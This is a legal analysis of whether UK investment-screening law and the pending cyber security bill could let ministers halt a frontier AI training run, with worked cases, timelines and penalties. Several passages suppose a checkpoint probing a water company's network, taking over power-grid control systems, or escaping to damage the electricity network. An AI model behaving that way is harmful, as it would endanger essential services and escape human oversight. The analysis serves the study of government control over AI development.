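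### Could renting a cluster be a trigger event?

The Act becomes more promising here because few developers own everything they train on. A company that leases a cluster for six months acquires a right in relation to the chips, and as a result it can use them. Under the wording of section 9, that is a trigger event. The *Explanatory Notes* to the Act support this reading, because they treat any right or interest in an asset as enough if it lets the holder use the asset or direct its use.

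On this reading, every builder who hires a van causes a trigger event. The exceptions in section 11 suggest that Parliament broadly intended this result, though a developer would object that it cannot have. Section 11 exempts individuals who acquire an asset wholly or mainly for purposes outside their trade, business or craft. A person buying a laptop for home use would not need that exemption if section 9 covered only major corporate purchases. Parliament then removed the exemption for land and for goods on certain export control lists, and gave none to businesses. The builder's van therefore falls within section 9, but the builder is safe from intervention because no minister could reasonably suspect that the hire threatens national security.

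Government guidance also supports the broad reading. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities and research bodies gives the example of a research centre that gains the right to use another organisation's laboratory equipment and software through a partnership. The guidance treats this as an acquisition of control, though no one has bought anything. The UK government's *Applicability of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which covers new gas and electricity projects, treats an operating contract, or even an agreement to connect to the grid, as a way to gain control. It adds that ministers can act when a company applies for the right to operate a project, before it is built. Neither document mentions computing clusters or binds a court, but a government that argued for the broad reading in court would be consistent with its own guidance.

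As under the export laws, the argument is weaker when a customer buys computing by the hour, with no right to any particular chip. Arguably the host then uses the chips and the customer only receives the result, much as someone who posts a letter does not use the postal van. The government would answer that "in relation to" is a loose phrase and that the customer's own code runs on the machines. Its case would be stronger for a frontier run than for most cloud work, because the host will normally reserve the chips for one customer throughout. No court has decided the point. A dedicated cluster on a fixed term probably qualifies, but an ordinary pay-as-you-go account may well not.

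Licensing a model's weights is easier to bring under the Act. Weights are information with economic value, and a licence gives the right to use them. The university guidance treats even a non-exclusive licence of intellectual property as an acquisition of control, and the statement on the call-in power includes an example in which a logistics company acquires a university's research on AI in robotics. A developer that licensed another company's weights as the starting point for its own run would cause a trigger event when the licence took effect. But many developers start from their own weights or from random numbers, so they don't need such a licence.

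A minister might argue that the finished model is itself an asset, which the developer acquires when the run ends. This stretches the word "acquire", because making something is not usually acquiring it, and the Act's structure assumes that someone obtains a right. The position is different if the developer has promised the weights to somebody else. The university guidance treats a sponsor's right to the results of future research as a planned acquisition, which ministers can call in before the results exist. A contract to hand over the finished model could therefore let the government intervene on the first day of training.

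### What ministers have ordered so far

The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a licence. The University of Manchester had agreed to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology use its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 designs, for camera chips that process images on the sensor, to develop, make and sell products. The Business Secretary prohibited this on 20 July 2022. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) treats the grant of the licence as a trigger event under section 9. It justifies the prohibition on the grounds that the technology has both civilian and military uses and could help to build capabilities that threaten the UK. The parties had notified the government of the deal voluntarily. The law firm Stevens & Bolton noted in *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) that they had no obligation to do so, because the deal concerned an asset and not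 a company.

The Manchester order is relevant to a training run because it stopped so little. The risk came from the transfer of intellectual property, and the order's stated effect was to prevent the Chinese company from acquiring it. The notice did not describe any ban on the university's own research. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) records that in January 2023 the minister changed the order to clarify the university's obligations regarding its employees and to let it share the technology in some circumstances with his agreement.

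An August 2024 order comes closer to controlling an activity. KXP Immingham needed an electricity generation licence to operate an 80-megawatt battery in England. According to the UK government's *Acquisition of control over an 80 megawatt battery energy storage system* (2024), granting the licence was a trigger event because it would let the company direct how the battery was used. The minister allowed it on two conditions. KXP must get approval before it changes the company that buys the battery's power and provides services to the grid, and that company may share only certain information about the site. These conditions govern how equipment is run, and they were imposed because a company gained the right to run it. It is hard to see why a minister could not, in principle, impose similar conditions on a cluster of chips.

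The government has also used the Act on computing businesses. In November 2024 it ordered FTDI Holding to sell its 80.2% stake in Future Technology Devices International, a Scottish chip designer, a stake it had bought in December 2021, before the Act was in force. Willow Vision's planned acquisition of the stake was a new trigger event and needed a new order, which took effect on 1 July 2026 (the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited*, 2026). The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a running list, also includes the purchase of Oxford Ionics by the American quantum computing company IonQ, so buyers from allied countries are not exempt. As of April 2026 no title in the list named a developer of frontier AI models, and a ban on training would be a new use of the Act.

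### Could a condition forbid training?

If a trigger event exists, the minister may bind "a person, or description of person", so one order could cover the developer, its directors and the owner of the data centre. The order could appoint someone to supervise the work and forbid the recipients to reveal its contents. It could also apply abroad to British nationals, UK residents, companies formed in the UK and anyone who carries on business in the UK. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, breach without a reasonable excuse can mean up to five years in prison, and managers are also liable if they consented to the breach or neglected their duties. Alternatively, the government can impose a civil penalty on a business of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of £50 billion would risk a penalty of £2.5 billion, plus any daily penalties.

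The terms may require only what addresses the relevant risk, and that risk must arise from the trigger event. A useful test is whether the risk would exist without the deal.

Suppose an investor buys 30% of a British developer that has been training frontier models for years. The minister may reasonably worry that the investor will get hold of the weights or push the company to cut corners on security. Terms that keep the investor away from the weights would deal with this. A ban on training would not, except by destroying the business the investor had bought into, and the danger from training predates the deal. The government could argue that the run would not happen without the investor's money. But an ordinary bank loan could pay for the same chips without causing a trigger event, which suggests that the danger comes from spending the money and not from gaining control. A court would probably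 find the ban too remote from the deal.

With a rented cluster the connection is much closer. The trigger event is the developer gaining use of the chips, and the feared harm is what it will do with them. A term forbidding training above a certain size on those chips would restrict the use the developer acquired. The developer might argue that the danger comes from its code, which it already had and could run elsewhere. This is a serious point if it has another suitable cluster, since blocking one lease would then do little about the danger. Otherwise, the developer needs the lease to train a frontier model with that code, and the minister can fairly say that the risk arises from the lease.

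The government's position still has two weaknesses. First, the published reasons in earlier cases have concerned who would get a technology or disrupt a service, whereas a ban based on the danger of training would apply equally to any tenant, however trustworthy. The government's statement does accept that some targets are so sensitive that ministers will investigate regardless of who the buyer is. Second, the statement promises that ministers will not use the call-in power to promote other objectives, and a developer would quote that promise if a minister seemed to be using one lease to make general AI policy.

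The other weakness is that a total ban must be necessary and proportionate, and the Act offers milder options. The minister could let the run continue with an inspector on site, require tests at each checkpoint, or forbid moving the weights out of the building. The government would struggle to justify a ban over fear of theft if tighter security would prevent it. It would have a stronger case for stopping the run if it feared the model itself, perhaps because earlier checkpoints had already shown they could attack computer networks.

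### Fifteen weeks for a 100-day run

The minister has 30 working days from the call-in to examine a deal, and can add 45 more if they reasonably believe that there is a risk and that the extra time is needed. Those 75 working days are about 105 calendar days, or more with bank holidays. The training run takes 100 days, so even if the minister called in the deal the day training began, the developer could finish the model before the government had to reach a decision.

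In practice the government would start late. The run in the previous section begins on 1 February 2027. If, as before, the minister is ready to act four weeks later, on 1 March (day 29), the first 30 working days end on 13 April (day 72), allowing for bank holidays in England. The extra 45 working days end on 17 June (day 137), after the run has finished on 11 May.

The examination can also last longer than 75 working days. If the minister formally demands information or calls a witness, the days until the person complies or the deadline passes do not count towards the 75. Once the 75 days are used up, the minister can extend the examination only with the acquirer's written agreement.

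These periods are maximums, and section 26 does not require the minister to wait until they end. A final order in the second week would be lawful if the minister had considered the developer's representations and had enough evidence to conclude that the risk probably existed. But predicting what a half-trained model will be able to do is slow and uncertain, and a hurried final order would be easier to challenge in court, as a later section explains. So whether the Act could stop a run depends on the interim order.

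The minister can make an interim order from the day of the call-in, without a vote in Parliament and without showing that the risk probably exists. The minister must show that the order would prevent or reverse "pre-emptive action", or limit its effects. Pre-emptive action is action that might prejudice the minister's functions in relation to the call-in. The *Explanatory Notes* give completing a purchase and merging two businesses as examples, and mention safeguarding assets until the examination is over.

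The government would argue that finishing a training run could prejudice its functions under the Act, because one of them is to decide whether the developer may use the cluster for this run, and that decision is worthless if the run is already over. By then the weights exist, and copies can be made quickly and may be impossible to trace. The developer would reply that the minister can still order it to delete the model, and that an interim order keeping all copies in the data centre would protect that option with much less disruption. The developer's argument is reasonable if the danger is that the finished model will be used or stolen. But if the danger could arise during training, for example because the developer is already letting checkpoints act on the internet, an order that only locks up the weights may be too weak.

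Checkpoints make it easier for the minister to argue that an interim order is proportionate, because a developer that has to pause keeps the 28 days of training it has done. If the order took effect at the start of 1 March and ended on 17 June without a final order, the developer could resume the next day and finish on 28 August instead of 11 May. That delay would be expensive in a fast-moving industry, but it would fall far short of destroying the project.

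However, a judge who doubted the minister's power to make a final order would also doubt an interim one. If the Act gave the minister no power to forbid training at the end of the examination, because the danger did not arise from the deal, there would be no such power for continued training to prejudice.

### Case 3 gives the minister the most to work with

In case 3 a foreign company rents a British data centre. The lease gives it the use of British land and chips, and the minister has learned of it within weeks, so the time limits are not a problem. A lease signed before the order was an obstacle under the export laws, but under this Act the lease is what allows the minister to intervene. The foreign company is probably carrying on business in the UK through the data centre, and even if it ignored the order, the landlord could not safely ignore it. An interim order requiring the landlord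 to suspend the tenant's access could halt the run the same day. This is the best use of the Act against a training run, and the order would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge if the government had solid evidence of a threat to national security.

The British company in case 2 rents its machines in America. The Act covers chips abroad only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people here. Engineers in London write the code, start the run and fix it when it breaks, which looks like a sufficient connection. The government's statement indicates that ministers will consider how strongly a foreign asset is tied to the UK, so the company might try to move supervision to an American office. An order could forbid the company to continue the run, because the Act allows orders to cover what British companies do abroad. It could also apply to the American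 host if the host did business here, as the large cloud companies do. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the order inside a Virginia data centre.

The Act could in theory apply even in Case 1, where a British company trains on its own cluster in England. The company gained the right to use its chips by buying them, and the minister could call in that purchase if it happened within the last five years, as it almost certainly did for chips good enough for frontier training. The Act dates a trigger event spread over several days to the last of them, so a minister could also try to treat a year of deliveries as one purchase that ended with the last delivery.

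The main obstacle is that the government can no longer call in a purchase once it has known about it for six months, and starting a new run does not restart that period. Companies announce large clusters and ministers often attend the openings, so the government is likely to know about the purchase early. The call-in provisions do not define awareness, so the government and the company could argue over whether knowing that the company owned chips counted as knowing about the particular purchase. If the company had bought a few hundred new chips in January for the run, the minister could call in only that purchase, and an order about those chips would leave the rest of the cluster running.

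In any of these cases, a careful developer could also seek clearance for its deal before training, which would stop the government from using the Act against the deal later. Parties may notify the government of a deal even when the law does not require it. The government then has 30 working days from accepting the notice to clear the deal or call it in, and it cannot reopen a cleared deal unless someone gave it false or misleading information. A developer that notified its lease in the autumn could have clearance before training began in February. To rely on that clearance, it would have to be honest about how it planned to use the chips, so the government would know about the run months before it started.

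## When an AI company's deal must be notified

Notifying the government of a deal under the 2021 Act is usually optional, but some deals are subject to mandatory notification, and the buyer may not complete them until the government has given clearance. This requirement is the only part of the Act that holds up a deal before any official has looked at it.

### Who has to notify

Whether a buyer must notify depends on what it acquires and on what the target company does. Under the regulations in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the duty applies when someone gains control of a company through its shares, its voting rights or enough votes to pass or block resolutions. Gaining only material influence does not trigger the duty, so an investor who takes 20% of a developer and a seat on its board does not have to notify, although ministers may still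 call in the deal. The duty also does not cover assets, so nobody has to report buying chips, leasing a cluster or licensing a model's weights.

The company must also carry on an activity listed in one of 17 schedules, each covering a sensitive area of the economy such as defence, energy or synthetic biology. Besides the schedule on AI, those on advanced robotics, computing hardware and data infrastructure are the most likely to cover an AI business. Under *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*, an activity counts only if the company carries it on in the United Kingdom. The company in case 2 probably meets that condition because its engineers do research and development in London, even though its chips are in America. The foreign developer in case 3 has a better argument that it does not meet the condition, since it may have nobody in Britain. The government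 would reply that training a model in a British data centre is itself development in Britain.

### Does a frontier developer fall within the AI schedule?

Schedule 3 to *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* defines AI as "technology enabling the programming or training of a device or software" to perceive environments through data, interpret data by processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The device or software must do all three "with a view to achieving a specific objective".

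A frontier developer would struggle to argue that it falls outside this definition. Its best argument is that a general-purpose model has no single job and therefore no "specific objective". But the developer trains the model first to predict text and then to follow instructions, and each of those is an objective. The definition also covers the technology that makes training possible, as well as the finished model. "Technology" has the same meaning here as in the export rules, and that meaning easily includes a developer's training methods.

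Meeting the definition is not enough, however. The company must research AI, or develop or produce something that uses it, for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security.

Suppose a London company is six weeks into training its first general-purpose model and has no customers or products. The company is clearly doing research or development, but the purpose of that work is less clear.

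The company would argue that the schedule depends on why it is training the model, not on what the model might be able to do. If a capability were enough, the three purposes would exclude hardly anyone who builds general models, and there would have been little point in listing them. UK government guidance gives some support to this argument, because the test in it is whether the target's AI work is "used for" a listed application, and a model still in training is not yet being used for anything.

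The government would answer that the schedule covers research, which normally comes before use, and does not require a listed purpose to be the main one. The same guidance gives speech recognition, emotion recognition and image classification as examples of identification, and vulnerability discovery as an example of cyber security. A developer that includes photographs and recordings in its training data so that the model can recognise what is in them has identification as one of its purposes from the start. If it plans to sell the model to security teams, cyber security is also one of its purposes from the start. Even a company that builds AI software to spot intruders in its own cluster may qualify, because the schedule does not require it to sell the software.

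The government has the better argument against almost any frontier developer, since these companies want their models to interpret images and sound and find faults in code. The company's argument is strongest for a start-up training a text-only model with no particular market in mind. The regulations also define cyber security as the activities necessary to *protect* networks and their users, so on a literal reading, a company that trained a model only to break into networks would fall outside the cyber security purpose.

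No court has ruled on these questions. A buyer who is unsure can ask the government for its view, but officials are unlikely to comment on hypothetical deals, according to the guidance, so a developer that asks before finding an investor may get no useful answer. The buyer must also choose the right form, because the government has to reject a mandatory notification made on the voluntary form or a voluntary one made on the mandatory form.

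### Two funding rounds for the same run

A hypothetical London developer sells a tool for finding flaws in software, which plainly brings it within the AI schedule. Its founders hold all 8 million of its shares. It needs £900 million for a training run due to start on 1 February 2027 and plans to raise this by issuing 3 million new shares at £300 each.

If one fund buys all 3 million new shares, it will own 27.3% of the 11 million total. That is above 25%, so the fund must notify the government and wait for approval. If two unrelated funds buy 1.5 million shares each, each will own 13.6%. Neither has to notify if the shares carry ordinary votes and the funds are not acting together. The developer still receives £900 million and can start the same training run.

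Suppose the single fund files its notification on 1 October 2026. The notification goes to the Investment Security Unit, which moved from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July. On the form, the fund states which sensitive areas the target works in and describes the target's activities there. The 30 working days for the initial review start only when officials accept the form as complete. Acceptance took an average of 11 working days for mandatory notifications in 2025–26, up from seven the year before, according to *UK Investment Screening* (2026), a review of recent developments by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

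| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | The fund files its notification |
| 16 October | Officials accept it, if they take the average time |
| 26 November | The initial review ends, and the government must clear the deal or call it in |
| 1 February 2027 | The developer had planned to start training |
| 15 March | A called-in deal reaches the end of its 75 working days |

If the government clears the deal in November, the developer has the money in time. If it calls the deal in, the fund may have to wait until mid-March, and the developer starts six weeks late unless it finds the money elsewhere. The wait could be longer, because the review period pauses when the government formally demands information. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published*, another law firm's summary, notes that the government is using such demands more often.

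Mandatory notification can postpone a training run without any order against the developer, but only if the run has not started and depends on the investor's money. A developer with enough cash to begin can train throughout the review. Developers can also often avoid the wait by choosing different investors.

### Completing without clearance

A notifiable deal completed without approval is legally void. The buyer may also face civil or criminal penalties, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions*. The maximum penalties are the same as for breaking an order under the Act, and include five years in prison and fines tied to worldwide turnover.

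That is a severe threat to an investor, but it does much less to stop a training run. Suppose the fund in the example pays its £900 million without filing, and the developer spends the money on computing. The fund's acquisition is void, but the developer still has its chips and its data centre contract, and no rule requires it to stop. It is unclear what would happen to the money already spent. The fund might demand it back, which could ruin the developer, but a creditor's claim would be a slow and uncertain way to stop the training run.

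The government has been lenient with buyers who fail to make a required notification. They can apply for approval afterwards, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner counted 42 such applications in 2025–26, down from 55. The government imposed no penalties and brought no prosecutions for failing to notify. Instead, it asked the parties to show that they had taken steps to avoid failing again. Investors in an AI developer could not count on the same treatment if they had deliberately hidden a deal during a scare about AI.

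### More filings, few interventions

Officials received 1,324 notifications under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* in the year to 31 March 2026, according to the government's latest annual report, published on 14 July 2026. That was 15% more than in the previous year and 46% more than in 2023–24. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) breaks the total down into 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 late applications.

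Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals during the year and called in 54, or 4.4%. They also called in six that nobody had notified, which they found by monitoring the market, as Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* explains. The total of 60 call-ins was up from 56 the year before. Final orders fell from 17 to nine, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), and only one of the nine blocked a deal. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, points out that the share of notified deals called in has barely changed in three years, even as the number of notifications has risen.

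AI accounted for at most 20% of notifications, since it was not among the three largest areas. Those were defence (58%), military and dual-use goods (23%) and critical suppliers to government (20%), according to Knights' *The NSIA annual report defence delays and the importance of due diligence*. The figures add up to more than 100% because one deal can fall into several areas. AI was also not among the three areas that final orders most often concerned, although data infrastructure was, with three of the nine orders.

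The six unnotified deals are the most relevant figure for a training run because the government would examine the rental of a cluster, if at all, without having been notified. Officials examined an unnotified deal about once every two months across the whole economy.

### The reform of 2025–26

The regulations have not changed since they took effect on 4 January 2022. On 22 July 2025 the government opened a 12-week consultation on updating them. It proposed to exclude from the AI schedule companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, and to add developers whose work creates or improves the capabilities of AI, speeds up computation, or produces technology that consumers cannot get. Frontier training runs fairly fit the first of these three descriptions.

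The government responded on 12 March 2026, in UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026). Some of the 25 respondents on AI had complained that the draft would still catch routine, low-risk business. Ministers agreed to exclude:

- everyday business use of AI products that are not sold to consumers
- running another company's AI under licence
- certain changes to AI systems, and tests of them, in the ordinary course of putting them to work.

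They also promised to refocus the main test on companies that create or modify AI systems. The test would therefore still cover a frontier developer, but no longer a bank that uses a licensed chatbot. The government has not publicly confirmed whether it will keep the three purposes. If it drops them, the London company in the sixth week of its first run would probably be within the schedule, whatever its model is for.

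Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not include one among its promised changes. Such a threshold would have tied the regulations more closely to training runs than any current provision does, because the parties to a deal would have had to work out how much computation the target used, but only when somebody bought a large enough stake.

The government plans to change the data infrastructure schedule to cover all data centres that a third party operates, and it refused to exempt small ones. In case 3, someone who took over the company that owns the rented building would then have to notify, but a developer that only rented the building would not.

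None of this appears to be law yet. *Greater certainty for British businesses*, the UK Government's announcement of the response, said that the existing rules would remain in force until new regulations took effect. Those regulations were due before Parliament later in 2026. RUSI's commentary of 28 September still described the changes as subject to secondary legislation, and there is no sign that ministers have made the regulations since. Both Houses had to approve the 2021 regulations in draft, and they would have to approve amendments made under the same power in the same way.

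Ministers have separately promised to exempt some internal reorganisations, in which a group moves a company from one subsidiary to another without changing its ultimate owner. Howard Kennedy's *Reforms to National Security and Investment regime announced* dates the promise to 22 July 2025. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found no details or timetable for it by September 2026. With an exemption, a group like Google would not have to notify the government when it rearranged its British AI companies, and the government would lose one of its few chances to hear about them. The promise concerns only the duty to notify, so ministers could presumably still call in a reorganisation that worried them.

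The whole package would change the number of notifications very little. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the government expects anything from 35 more a year to 10 fewer. Compared with the current 1,324, that is a rise of less than 3% or a fall of less than 1%.

### What the government would learn about a run

The government learns from a notification who is gaining control of an AI company, how large a stake they are taking and what the company does. During the review, officials could also ask the developer in the example how it planned to spend the £900 million, and a truthful answer would reveal the run two months or more before it began. But officials would have to ask, because neither the Act nor the regulations require a company to report that it is about to start a training run, how large the run will be or what the model can do at each checkpoint.

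The duty to notify also does not cover the arrangements where the information would be most useful. In case 3, the lease gives ministers their strongest ground for an order, but nobody has to report it because it is an asset deal. In case 1, the government must be notified only if an investor crosses one of the thresholds. Google DeepMind has had the same owner since 2014, so it could keep training models in London without anyone having to notify the government.

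## Ordering a data centre to act under the cyber security legislation

Export and investment law are both hard to apply to a British company that trains a model in the UK on chips it has owned for years, because there is no export or sale. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate large data centres because of the service they provide, whoever owns them. A minister could give a direction to any organisation the Bill regulates, with no export or sale required, if a threat to a computer system endangered national security.

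### Not yet law

By early December 2026 the bill had not received royal assent, so no part of it was in force. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. It entered the Lords on 25 June, and peers began examining it in detail on 1 September (compliancehub.wiki, 2026). On 24 November MPs considered the Lords' changes and rejected one by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, 2026). The Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, so the text could still change (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

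Royal assent would not bring the direction power into force. According to the UK government's factsheet *Power to direct regulated entities*, updated in March 2026, ministers must first make further regulations, including some on how to calculate a company's turnover for fines. Compliancehub.wiki does not expect the bill to have much practical effect until about 2028. A worried government could bring the power into force earlier, but the 100-day run that begins on 1 February 2027 would probably finish before it took effect.

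Until then, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply. They require operators of essential services, such as energy and water suppliers, to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. According to the factsheet, the government currently has no legal power to direct these organisations to act against a threat to national security. A minister therefore could not use cyber security law to stop a training run this winter. The rest of this section treats the direction power as if it were in force.

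### Which data centres would be covered

The bill would make running a large data centre an essential service. It measures size by rated IT load, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. The UK Parliament's text of the bill as introduced sets the threshold at 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations and 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which a company runs only for its own business.

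A frontier training run would easily exceed both thresholds. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so one megawatt supports roughly 800 chips and 10 megawatts roughly 8,000. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of these chips, which would have needed about 20 megawatts. A company could try spreading its chips over several sites of 9 megawatts each and argue that none qualifies, but this would make the run slower and more awkward.

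The other regulated persons include providers of cloud computing and other digital services, larger companies that manage IT systems for clients, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical to an essential service. The bill has no separate category for AI developers. A developer would be covered if it operated a big enough data centre, or perhaps if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier to hospitals or power companies that depended on its models. The bill would probably not cover a start-up training its first model in rented space, but it would cover the start-up's landlord.

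Ministers could also add new "essential activities" by regulations, but training would be an odd choice. In June the minister in charge of the bill told the Commons that it covered services whose disruption could cause serious harm and threaten life, and which had few substitutes (Hansard (2026)). Stopping a training run would not put people at risk in the way that stopping a water company's systems would, and the government would be worried about the run continuing.

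### The tests for a direction

According to the government's factsheet, the Secretary of State may give a direction only on the view that:

- a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant network and information system, or the threat of one, gives rise to a risk to national security
- the direction is necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

So the danger has to come through a computer system. A minister who feared that a new model would teach terrorists to make a pathogen could show a risk to national security, but not a compromise of any network. A fear of mass unemployment would fall short for the same reason. A model that could break into hospital computers would fit much better, since hospitals are among the services that the regulations protect.

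It is less clear whose system must be at risk. The factsheet refers to "a relevant network and information system", which could include a hospital's system even when the direction goes to a data centre. But the minister told MPs that the power would apply where an actual or threatened compromise of regulated entities' own systems endangered national security. On that narrower reading, the government could not direct a data centre whose own systems were neither compromised nor under threat just because a model running there threatened a hospital.

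Under the narrower reading, the minister could order the hospital to defend itself but could not order the data centre to stop the attack. A judge would probably try to avoid this odd result if the wording allowed. But the power exists to make regulated organisations secure, and a data centre operator could fairly argue that Parliament did not intend to make it answerable for everything its customers' software might do to other people. Courts may look at what a minister told Parliament about a bill, but normally only if the Act is ambiguous.

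### Could a training run be the threat?

If the government fears only that the finished model will be too capable, it faces the difficulty that during an ordinary training run the data centre's machines are working as intended and are not under attack. It would have to argue that the run creates the threat of a later compromise, when someone uses the model to attack the power grid. "Threat" is a broad word, and the test as described in the factsheet does not require the compromise to be imminent.

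The developer would answer that the run can lead to harm only if it finishes the model, the model has the feared ability, and somebody then misuses the model or loses control of it. Each step gives the government another chance to act. The factsheet also describes the power as a response to "imminent or live threats", although this phrase is in its introduction and not in the legal test. On these facts, the developer would have the better argument for most of the run. The government's argument might become the stronger one near the end, if tests on a late checkpoint showed that it could already take over the kind of control system that power companies use and the developer planned to release it within days.

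The government's case would be far stronger if the model already posed a threat during training. Developers sometimes test checkpoints before a run ends, and may let them run code or use the internet. If a checkpoint had begun probing a water company's network, the threat would already exist, and continuing the run would make the model more capable. A direction to stop the run and disconnect the model would then fit the bill's purpose well, provided the broader reading of whose system must be at risk was correct.

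A training run could also be the target of an attack. The factsheet gives the example of a state-backed intruder who has entered an essential service's network and uses its ordinary tools to avoid detection. If such an intruder were in an AI data centre trying to steal the weights, the data centre's own system would be compromised, which would satisfy even the narrower reading. The minister could order an investigation and, if the intruder could not otherwise be removed, require the operator to take the machines offline. But the justification would end once the network was clear of the intruder, and the developer could then resume training from its last checkpoint.

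### Could a direction say "switch off"?

A direction could require a regulated organisation to take, or refrain from, specified actions within a set time. That wording is broad enough to cover an order to stop a computation or not to start another. The minister came close to saying so in June, when MPs asked for an AI kill switch. According to Hansard, he replied that a direction could, for instance, require an entity to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

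His example is about a power company that finds that a model it uses is dangerous. Using a model is different from training one, but a data centre does both by running software on its chips, so it is hard to see why the minister could stop one and never the other. The word "isolate" raises a more serious difficulty. If the operator can disconnect the cluster from every outside network, a model inside could no longer reach the water company, and the government would have to explain why the training must stop as well. It might answer that isolation can fail, or that staff inside the building cannot be trusted to maintain it. It would need evidence for either claim because, according to the factsheet, the minister is expected to consider alternatives and economic effects before giving a direction.

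The minister would normally have to consult the organisation before issuing a direction, but could skip this if consultation would be contrary to national security. A direction needs no vote in Parliament, so without consultation the minister could issue one the same day. Neither an ordinary control order nor a final order under the investment law could easily be made that fast.

MPs might not see the direction, because the minister would have to lay a copy before Parliament except where this would harm national security or unreasonably damage somebody's commercial interests. In February, Ben Spencer, who led for the Conservatives on the bill, asked whether Parliament would have some mechanism to examine directions that the government had redacted. The minister said yes. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)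 records that Spencer raised a point of order about that answer two weeks later. The natural candidate to examine redacted directions is the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. But in June the minister rejected a proposal to send the committee classified material from a report on hostile states, saying that such a report fell outside the committee's current remit.

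### A company's own cluster and a rented one

In case 1, if the British company's cluster has a rated IT load of 10 megawatts or more, the company is itself a regulated person, and the minister can give the direction straight to the people running the computation. The power applies regardless of when the company bought its chips or whether it plans to export the weights. This is the first power in the sequence that could bind such a company without an earlier purchase to examine. Google DeepMind would be in the same position if it operated a large enough data centre in the UK.

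In case 3, the regulated person is probably the landlord, for which the threshold is only 1 megawatt. A direction could require the landlord to suspend the foreign tenant's access to the machines. The landlord would be reluctant to lose a large customer, but it has a business in Britain to protect and no reason of its own to finish the model. If the tenant ran the whole building itself, the tenant might be the operator. The bill requires operators outside the United Kingdom to nominate a representative in the country, and the government amended it in June so that ministers could serve notices about directions on that representative.

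The bill would be much less useful in case 2, where the chips are in America. The London developer does not operate the data centre, and the thresholds for British data centres do not apply to one in Virginia. The American host may be regulated for the cloud services it sells to British customers, but a court would want clear statutory wording before it let a minister use that connection to switch off machines abroad.

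Cases 1 and 3 both still require the compromise, or the threat of one. A minister with only a general worry about the next model would have no lawful ground for giving a direction, even to the right recipient.

### Fines that a developer could afford

A company that ignored a direction could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The 10% limit is higher only for companies with a turnover above £170 million a year. The government intends to presume that the relevant turnover is that of the organisation that received the direction, not of its whole group, so the British subsidiary of a very rich company might be fined as if it were a fairly small company.

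The London developer that raised £900 million for its run would face a maximum fine of £17 million if it had little revenue, which is less than 2% of what it raised. For a continuing breach, the maximum is £100,000 a day, or £7.2 million for the 72 days from 1 March to the end of the run on 11 May. A developer that expected large profits from the model might decide to keep training and pay the fines. The landlord in case 3 would probably comply, since a fine of 10% of turnover could cost it far more than losing one tenant's rent.

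Enforcement also takes several steps. The minister notifies the company of the suspected breach, considers its response, and only then issues a decision, which can demand immediate compliance and impose the fine. The factsheet mentions no prison terms, which the export and investment laws do include, and no power for officials to enter the building and turn off the machines themselves.

### Sobel's kill switch

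In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12), set out in *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). It would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, in an AI emergency. Sobel worked on the clause with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including seven from Labour, two Conservatives and one from Plaid Cymru.

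For there to be an emergency, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- one or more relevant network and information systems had suffered a security or operational compromise
- the use or operation of an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to it
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

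NC12 was in one respect stricter than the government's own power, because it required a compromise to exist already, while the government's power also applies to a threatened one.

NC12 was also poorly suited to models still in training. It defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. A model on day 29 of its first training run normally has no users outside the company. If it escaped and damaged the electricity network, the minister could believe that a catastrophe was under way and still be unable to show that it met NC12's definition of an emergency.

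A minister might have some ways round this. The bill would make large data centres essential services, so a developer that let a checkpoint help manage the developer's own cluster would arguably have made the model available to the operator of an essential service. The developer would reply that "made available to" implies somebody other than the company making the model. The power over whole data centres might serve the minister better, because NC12 did not expressly require the emergency to have begun at the data centre being shut down. If a company's released model was causing the emergency, the minister could therefore argue for closing the site where the company was training the next one, but would have to show a reason beyond general alarm.

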